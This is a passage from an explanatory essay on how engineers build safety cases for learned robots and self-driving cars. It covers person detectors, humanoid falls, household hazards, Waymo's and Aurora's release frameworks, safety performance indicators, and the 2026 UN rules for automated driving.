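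Bricher and Müller tested four kinds of learned person detector with a camera that also measures depth. With the best one, a robot's screwdriving task took over 15 percent less time than with a laser scanner. At distances below 4 metres, body-part detectors measured the depth of most body parts to within about 15 centimetres, but beyond 5 metres errors could exceed half a metre. The researchers set their error bounds at the average error plus one standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, about one in six would exceed such a bound.

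In some poses, the tested approach did not detect a person at all. The protective-distance formula has a term for errors in a person's measured position, but no term for failing to detect the person. Bricher and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study with one test subject and one task, not a certified safety system.

Certified equipment can include learned detectors. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the company's AI camera sensor, which stops a machine when a person enters a danger zone, had been certified to SIL 1. That grade allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures as SIL 2. However, a white paper from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, describes technical and legislative obstacles that keep AI out of safety-critical settings.

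### A guided vehicle with a simple safeguard

In a driverless warehouse vehicle, learned software can plan the route and steer while a conventional safeguard, a certified laser scanner, monitors a zone ahead and can stop the vehicle independently of the software. A vehicle that travels at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2.4 metres to stop, so the zone has to be at least that long. The vehicle will then stop for a person standing in its path even if the learned software misclassifies every object in the warehouse.

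This is the simple checker described earlier, with its own means of detection. Engineers still have to list what the scanner can miss. A scanner that covers one horizontal plane near the floor detects legs, but it may miss raised forks or the edge of a loading dock. Somebody could also step out from behind a shelf too close for the vehicle to stop. The list is much shorter than for a car, and the warehouse owner can shorten it further by moving shelves, closing aisles to pedestrians or lowering the speed limit near corners.

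The safety argument is harder to make when a vehicle has to behave more like a human forklift driver, who watches whether people make eye contact or wave the vehicle through and adjusts speed and distance accordingly. One published assurance case covers a mobile robot that uses a learned component for this task. The dangerous error is detecting that someone has given way when they have not.

The engineers who wrote it do not base the argument on a list of known weaknesses in learned models, because they think nobody could show that such a list is complete. They make two separate claims instead:

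- The component makes the dangerous error in no more than one of *N* cases, as shown by tests on fresh data at a stated level of confidence.
- The developers have reduced the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and stopped only when further improvement would cost too much for the benefit.

Both claims are necessary because a component can be as good as current technology allows and still be too dangerous. The engineers give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that misreads one stop sign in 200. They suggest 99.99 percent confidence for the first claim. If *N* is 10,000, reaching that confidence requires about 92,000 relevant test cases without an error, all representative of the warehouse where the robot will work. The engineers don't set a value for *N*, so their argument is still a plan rather than a finished safety case.

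The consequences of an error depend on what the robot is allowed to do with the learned component's output. If the scanner still stops the robot for anyone within 2.4 metres, a false detection should cause only a hard stop. But if the developer shortens the scanner's zone whenever a person seems to have given way, the learned component itself becomes a safety function.

### Learned safety functions in European law

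The same distinction matters under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). A European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories that require third-party conformity assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. That category would include a learned detector responsible for stopping the machine, if its behaviour counts as self-evolving, but probably not a learned route planner behind a certified scanner.

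It is unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as "self-evolving". Its parameters stay fixed, so it does not evolve in the ordinary sense. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that most trained models should count anyway, because training has already made their behaviour complex and hard to predict. This broader reading suits the safety problem, since a fixed model can still fail to detect a person, but Intertek has a commercial interest in more products needing assessment.

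IBF Solutions reports that the EU amended the regulation in July 2026 while simplifying its rules on AI, so manufacturers have to work from the amended text.

### Robots that can fall when they stop

Stopping is a safe response for a robot arm or a warehouse cart, but a two-legged robot needs power and working software to stay upright, so switching it off may make it fall on someone. Current humanoids average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from an IEEE study group. Nearly all of these robots have hard outer surfaces. The report warns that a falling robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

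If the average humanoid fell like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at about 7 m/s and the fall would release about 530 joules. The 10 kg arm in the earlier example carries far less energy, about 0.3 joules, at the speed the contact limits permit.

The possibility of a fall also increases the protective distance a robot needs. If the fall takes one second, a person walking towards the robot covers 1.6 metres in that time, and the robot can land up to 1.63 metres from its feet. Even before allowing for reaction time and measurement errors, the clear space around the robot would have to extend more than 3.2 metres, and few homes have that much room.

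Designers can make the robot crouch or sit down in an emergency instead of cutting its power. The balancing software, joint sensors and motors then have to keep working, so they become part of the safety function. They are much harder to verify than a switch that disconnects a motor.

Existing standards do not address this problem in industry. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around. ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial settings. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill the gap but is still a committee draft. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, gave May 2028 as the target for publication, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준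 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

The new standard will not cover homes, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. Le Fil Robotique reports that a revised ISO 13482 was awaiting final approval in September 2026. China has proposed writing at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The European regulation will therefore take effect before manufacturers have a specific international standard for showing that a walking robot is safe.

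### Homes and hazards that depend on meaning

Homes have no agreed operational design domain (ODD), whereas a factory can train its workers, mark its floors and keep children out. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who describes homes with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Koetsier adds that no one can tell from a polished demonstration how a robot handles rare and ambiguous situations. Cass wants companies to show instead that their robots keep learning from failures, though iMerit has a commercial interest in robots needing more data.

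The factory arguments rest on assumptions that may not hold in a home. The later pain tests involved people of working age, and their results may not apply to a small child or a frail adult. Children also run faster than 1.6 m/s and may hang on to the robot. A home robot that kept 3 metres from everyone would be of little use, especially for helping someone out of bed. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to touch and hold people in this way, which existing standards for collaborative robots do not allow for. Such a robot may leave the person hanging in its arms if it stops halfway, or drop them if it loses power.

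Household robots that follow spoken instructions can also create danger without touching anybody. A robot asked to clear the kitchen counter might put a knife on a low table beside a toddler, who is likely to grab it and could be cut. The robot may have correctly detected the knife, the table and the child, and moved slowly and gently, so a list of perception failures would not include this mistake. Similarly, a pan on a stove may be harmless when it is empty and the stove is off, but dangerous when it contains hot oil and its handle sticks out over the edge.

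Such hazards are hard to list one by one. Three hundred household objects form 44,850 pairs, and the danger can also depend on where the objects are, whether they are hot and who is in the room. Designers can shorten the list by grouping objects by the harm they can do, such as cutting, burning, poisoning or falling. A rule against leaving anything sharp within a child's reach covers thousands of combinations, much as one entry for camera saturation covers many kinds of glare. But the robot still has to recognise that a broken glass is sharp and that a chair puts a high shelf within reach.

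Testers can show a model pictures or simulated rooms and count how many hazards it recognises, but even a high score may leave a lot of risk. If a robot does 50 tasks a day, one task in 100 involves a hazard, and the robot recognises 99 percent of those hazards, it will miss one about every 200 days. A fleet of 10,000 such robots would miss about 50 a day. Most of these misses might cause no injury, but the score does not show how many would. It also covers only the hazards the testers thought of. In addition, a model that correctly names a hazard in a picture may still carry out the instruction that creates it.

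Refusing an instruction isn't always safe either. If a robot detects danger while carrying a pan of hot oil, it should probably put the pan down somewhere safe before it stops. To do that, it has to recognise a safe place, so even its emergency response depends on perceiving and understanding the room.

### No injury record to compare with people's

Waymo's safety record can be compared with that of human drivers because both have known mileage and reported crashes. Humanoid and household robots have no comparable public record of injuries per hour of work near people. Koetsier reports that humanoid companies are about ten years behind self-driving companies in building systems to learn from failures in use. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with less attention to standards and cybersecurity.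 Research on collision avoidance or falls can improve a design, but it does not measure how often robots in use hurt people.

The human benchmark is also less clear than for driving. A robot that loads a dishwasher could be compared with a person doing the same job, but few people report a cut finger to the police or an insurer, so there is little data on human injuries. A robot that lifts a patient needs a different benchmark, and one that does both jobs needs a separate record for each. The hours a robot operates in an empty room provide no evidence about the danger of it falling on somebody.

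Even with good records, the evidence would take years to collect. Suppose the target is at most one serious injury per million hours near people. A company would need about three million such hours without a serious injury to claim with 95 percent confidence that its robots meet the target. A thousand household robots that each work near people for two hours a day would take about four years to reach that total, and their software would almost certainly change during that time.

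## How real safety cases combine these arguments

A company cannot test new software over 275 million miles of driving before releasing it, so it has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. Waymo and a few others have published their methods for doing this, but not complete safety cases with results.

### Waymo's release criteria

In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot left by sensor placement. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to someone. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into a car. The safety case covers the whole ride-hailing service, including remote assistance and roadside help.

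Waymo's twelve release criteria form the branches of the safety case. Its descriptions of the criteria make it possible to sort them by how much they depend on lists, though Waymo does not do this itself.

| Criterion | Main evidence | Dependence on a list |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards and their causes, rated by probability and worst plausible harm | High |
| Cybersecurity | Known threats and vulnerabilities | High |
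| Verification and validation | Tests attached to each requirement | High |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that other road users start | High |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs found in driving and simulation | High |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | High |
| Rules of the road | Tests of each applicable rule, and rates of compliance | Medium |
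| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and others | Medium |
| High-severity scenarios | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios, and how often new ones turn up | Medium |
| Predicted collisions | Real and simulated collisions per million miles, compared with people's | Low |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Low |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service | Low |

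Half of the criteria therefore depend heavily on engineers having listed the right things. Waymo can meet these criteria even if some listed problems remain unsolved. If a requirement fails its test, Waymo assesses the risk and puts anything above "very low" into a tracking process with deadlines.

Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine the risks from such different sources into one number. At Waymo, the owner of each method reports to a steering committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board weighs the criteria together without ranking any above the others, although one event has sometimes been enough to block a release. Waymo does not publish its targets, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the criteria are.

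The board also decides how many miles the new software may drive, in which cities, and how quickly it reaches the fleet. These restrictions limit the harm from failures that nobody listed. Suppose a release has an unknown fault that causes a crash every 100,000 miles. If the release went to an entire fleet that drives four million miles a week, the fault would cause about 40 crashes in the first week, compared with about two if only 5 percent of the fleet had it.

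The criterion on road rules includes success rates per encounter for "prioritized compliance behaviors". Outsiders would need such a rate to judge Waymo's school-bus fix. If stopping for school buses is one of the prioritised behaviours, the company should already have that rate.

### Following one claim down to its evidence

Waymo writes its safety case as tables in ordinary language. For each criterion, it makes a two-part claim that the criterion is reasonable and that there is credible evidence the release meets it. Waymo has explained the collision avoidance example most fully.

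| Level | Claim or evidence | What it takes from a list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service poses no unreasonable risk | All three groups of hazards |
| 2 | The car's driving behaviour poses no unreasonable risk | The behavioural hazards |
| 3 | The release handles conflicts that others start at least as well as a model of an attentive driver | The types of conflict |
| 4a | The model driver is a reasonable standard | Nothing; this is a judgement |
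| 4b | The tests are credible evidence | The scenarios, which must represent the operational design domain (ODD) |
| 5 | Simulation results for this release | The scenarios themselves |

At the bottom level, engineers run the candidate software through a fixed set of scenarios and record collisions and serious injuries, as *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes. They then score each group of scenarios. Suppose a group has 200 scenarios, and the software does better than the model driver in 30, worse in 20 and equally well in the rest. The software still comes out ahead overall, even if all 20 worse results involve cyclists emerging from deep shade. Waymo uses other criteria to examine individual events, so somebody may still notice the pattern.

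The claim also covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, and only a car without faults. This branch of the case would not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus, because that car starts the conflict itself. Waymo's diagram also shows weaker evidence for the most severe outcomes.

### Aurora and the Open Autonomy framework

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) reports that the first group to use a safety case for self-driving cars was the Uber group whose car had earlier killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Aurora acquired the group in 2021 and adopted its framework. Aurora's case makes five main claims. Three are that its vehicle drives proficiently, is fail-safe, and can cope with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The other two are that the company continuously evaluates and improves the vehicle and its safety processes, and that the company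 is trustworthy.

Wagner and Carlan's framework, which they developed at the safety consultancy Edge Case Research, groups similar claims under three headings. "Live It Right" covers the company's management and safety culture, "Engineer It Right" covers the design, and "Operate It Right" covers what happens in service.

For the design part, engineers first list the accidents that could happen, then the hazards that could lead to each accident, then the causes of each hazard. They arrange the causes in a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations produce the hazard, and estimate how often each cause will occur.

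For example, suppose a car meets a pedestrian in its path under a low sun once every 10,000 miles. Its main perception system misses one such pedestrian in 1,000, and a separate emergency brake fails to react in one in 100 of those cases. Multiplying these figures gives one collision per billion miles. But if the same glare also affects the brake's sensor, the brake might fail in half of those cases. The rate would then be one collision per 20 million miles, 50 times as high, even though every entry on the list of causes was correct.

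The framework therefore does not treat the fault tree as final. Once the system is in service, the developer has to compare the assumed rates with the observed rates. This can correct a wrong rate fairly quickly, but a missing cause is harder to find because the tree contains no rate for it. Wagner and Carlan also warn developers against setting low initial safety goals in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs.

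### What UL 4600 adds to a list

Both frameworks draw on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020. It gives developers a long list of topics that their safety case should address, along with known pitfalls, but does not prescribe particular tests. For perception, the draft put to a vote required at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*.

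Under the standard, whether a risk is acceptable depends on its effect on the product's overall risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that engineers using ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for component faults, tend instead to make each hazard acceptable individually, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to quantify the total risk. If 500 hazards each cause one serious crash per ten billion miles, each looks excellent on its own, but together they cause one per 20 million miles.

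UL 4600 also requires developers to plan for the possibility that their safety case is wrong. They do this with safety performance indicators, which are metrics with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the case. Lagging indicators count past harm or violations, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, can warn developers earlier, and the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone.

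### One indicator with a threshold

Suppose a developer claims that a car's main perception system misses an obstacle in the car's path no more than once per 100,000 miles. The system cannot record its own misses. But if the car has a separate emergency brake with its own sensor, reviewers can check the recording each time the brake activates and count how often the main system had missed a real obstacle.

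A fleet that drives four million miles a week should then have no more than 40 such events a week on average. The count varies by chance, so the developer might set the threshold at 55. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of more than 55 events in a week is about 1 percent.

| Change | Expected events per week | Chance of a breach in one week |
|---|---|---|
| None; the rate is exactly at the limit | 40 | 1 percent |
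| All misses rise by a quarter | 50 | About 20 percent |
| All misses double | 80 | More than 99 percent |
| Misses in construction zones rise tenfold, from 0.4 to 4 | 43.6 | About 4 percent |

This indicator would almost certainly reveal a doubling of all misses within a week, but a 25 percent increase could take several weeks to breach its threshold, and a serious problem in construction zones could take months. A separate indicator for construction zones would work much better, but the developer has to list them as a condition to monitor. A small fleet also gets a slower warning. At 100,000 miles a week, a comparable threshold would be four events, and a doubling of the miss rate would breach it only about 5 percent of the time.

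A breach is strong evidence that the claim is false, but a claim can also be false without a breach. For example, if the main system and the emergency brake both miss the same pedestrian, the count stays the same. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) emphasises this asymmetry and notes that a safety case is too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim.

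They propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a serious accident happens without an earlier breach of any lower-level indicator, the developer should treat it as a failure of the monitoring as well as of the car. After a breach, the developer may have to slow the cars down, keep them out of certain areas or ground the whole fleet. How quickly it has to act depends partly on fleet size, because a larger fleet encounters the same danger more often.

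### Recording reasons for doubt

Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might be false. For the collision-avoidance claim, one defeater is that the simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones. Another is that the set of scenarios leaves out an important kind of conflict.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters central. Engineers record each one, then refute it, change the argument, or accept it as a remaining doubt and explain why it does not matter much. They should stop only when they think no credible new information would change the decision. They could address the first defeater above by replaying recordings of real pedestrians through the perception system and comparing the detection rates with those in simulation.

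Ratiu and colleagues apply similar scrutiny to safety performance indicators and record eleven objections, including that there may be no good enough set of indicators for a complex system in an open environment, and that the response to a breach may come too late.

Defeaters are useful against the enumeration argument because they turn "we have listed the hazards" into a claim that somebody has to attack. But like a list of hazards, a list of defeaters can be incomplete, because engineers can only record the hazards and doubts they have thought of.

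New designs bring new defeaters. Some driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes in images and text and produces driving commands, sometimes with a written explanation. The driving commands may not depend on the explanation. This is an obvious defeater if a developer offers an explanation that mentions a pedestrian at a crossing as evidence that the system perceives pedestrians. Engineers could test for it by hiding the pedestrian from the image and checking whether both the text and the braking change.

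### Several arguments with the same flaw

Developers often defend a safety case by pointing out that it does not depend on any single method. This helps less if the methods tend to be wrong at the same time.

Suppose a developer has three arguments for releasing new software, and each has a 10 percent chance of passing an unsafe version. If their errors are independent, all three will pass only one unsafe version in 1,000. But if half of each argument's errors come from one shared flaw, all three will pass about one in 20, and adding a fourth argument with the same flaw would hardly change this.

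The perception model is an obvious source of such a flaw. If it does not detect people lying in the road, they may be missing from the labels on recorded drives. Simulations built from these labels would then omit these people, as would automatic counts of near misses. Scenario tests, predicted crash rates and safety performance indicators could therefore all give good results, and the arguments would look diverse even though they all depended on what one model had detected.

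Better safety cases include evidence that does not depend on the model. Testers can put a dummy on a track at a known position, and police reports and insurance claims record crashes whether or not the car detected them. A second type of sensor helps if it fails in different situations from the first. Crash records are probably the most independent evidence, but they arrive only after people have faced the risk.

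Arguments also can't back each other up if each one covers something different. For example, Waymo's collision-avoidance tests cannot make up for a mistake in its analysis of road rules. If all twelve criteria have to be right, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that they all are is 54 percent. Waymo intends its methods to overlap, which should reduce this problem, but it has not published enough for outsiders to judge how much they overlap.

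### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. Favarò and colleagues summarise two of her criticisms: developers often assemble the case afterwards from favourable results, and the usual tree diagrams encourage bias by presenting claims as if they were independent.

The best-known example of the danger is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. They had a list of hazards but did not examine it sceptically enough.

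Waymo replies to Leveson mostly with procedures. Its tables have a column for the limits of each argument and another for alternatives and why they were rejected. The team that writes the case is separate from the teams that run the tests, and a third reviewer checks the result for bias. These precautions are sensible, but all three groups work for Waymo. The alternatives column also covers less than a record of defeaters would, because an engineer can reject every alternative without asking how the chosen method might fail.

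Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a safety argument does not show whether the driving system is good or bad. Waymo's low crash rate does not show whether writing a safety case makes cars safer, because the company was using its test methods before it set them out as a formal case. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know how often writing or reviewing a case led a developer to find a hazard, delay a release or change the design.

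### The UN rules of June 2026

An outside reviewer counters confirmation bias more directly, and new international rules would require one in many countries. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation for automated driving systems. The first binds the countries that apply it, while each country has to put the second into its own law. The United States and China take part only in the second.

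The two texts have largely the same technical content, according to a summary of the drafts by the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026). A manufacturer must have a safety management system and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. It must show that its driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver within the ODD. The evidence is expected to include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that outsiders must audit the safety management system, and that simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria.

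The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted them, said they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria (statement reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). This makes it harder for developers to tune a car to a published test, but the result depends heavily on the reviewers' skill.

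Lists are still important in this scheme. Regulators will audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The word "foreseeable" limits what they can demand. A stopped school bus or a closed freeway lane is clearly foreseeable, but a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle is open to argument. For unforeseeable situations, the rules depend on monitoring, which finds problems only after the cars are on the road.

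The binding regulation is not yet in force. Under an official notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted when that period ends in late January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. An official at the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, described the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework.

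Britain has a similar benchmark. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The United States has no federal requirement for a safety case. In 2021, Waymo proposed that developers certify their own detailed safety cases as a first step towards regulation. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited comments on the draft global rules, including their technical merit, effect on innovation and any conflict with existing US standards. The agency's own plan focuses on testing driving competencies. If it adopts the global rules but keeps US self-certification, manufacturers would have to write safety cases, but regulators would not have to approve them before the cars went on sale.
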